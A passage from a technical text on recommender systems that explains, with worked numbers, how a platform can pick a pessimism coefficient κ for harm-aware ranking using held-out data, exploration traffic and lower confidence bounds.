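Exploring for harm takes more views than the small catalogue suggests. At a hundred views each, 100,000 new uploads need ten million views. If the platform wants to rule out a report rate above 0.1 percent, each upload needs about 3,000 views without a report, or 300 million in all. Exploration also harms the people who see a harmful item, and later gains for other users don't undo that harm. For severe harms, it is better to send uncertain items to reviewers than to test them on viewers.

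### Choosing κ from held-out data

A platform that picks κ on the data that trained its harm model will choose too small a value, because the model's errors are smaller on those data than on new data. Qiao and colleagues split users in a way that would also work here. They fit their models on 200 users, choose between candidate rules on 400 others, set the final risk control on another 200, and test on the rest.

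If the platform values harm linearly, the team can set κ by comparing predicted harm with observed harm, as the click experiments suggested, in held-out data on the uncertain items that the plain ranking selects. Suppose items like B have a predicted harm of 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and an observed harm of 0.09. The difference of 0.04 is 0.4 standard deviations, so κ should be about 0.4, which changes nothing in the catalogue of six. Estimating the observed harm with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 800 held-out views, which the team can pool across many such items.

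The held-out records must include items that a cautious system would not have shown. Buckman and colleagues point out that tuning the amount of pessimism requires trying each policy in the real environment, which isn't possible when learning from a fixed log. Exploration traffic partly solves this. If some lists contain three items drawn at random from the six, each item appears in half of those lists, but any particular set of three appears in only one in 20. Estimating each item's value and adding the estimates is therefore much more efficient than waiting for complete lists to match, provided that items don't affect one another's clicks and reports.

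Choosing the κ with the best held-out result brings back the optimizer's curse on a smaller scale, since each result is a noisy estimate. *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (2025) describes the standard answer, which is to compute a lower confidence bound on the value of each κ and pick the κ with the highest bound. Suppose the held-out net value is 1.50 for κ = 0, 1.46 for κ = 1.5 and 1.28 for κ = 2, with standard errors of 0.06, 0.02 and 0.01. Subtracting two standard errors gives lower bounds of 1.38, 1.42 and 1.26, so the platform would choose κ = 1.5, although κ = 0 has the highest estimate.

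A platform with a fixed limit on harm can instead use the smallest κ that meets the limit. With a limit of 0.15 per list and the estimates in the table, that κ is about 1.1, the value at which D replaces E. The team should check larger values as well as smaller ones, because harm doesn't always fall as a rule gets stricter. With the variance penalty, estimated harm is 0.12 at a coefficient of 10, 0.37 at 20 and 0.08 at 40.
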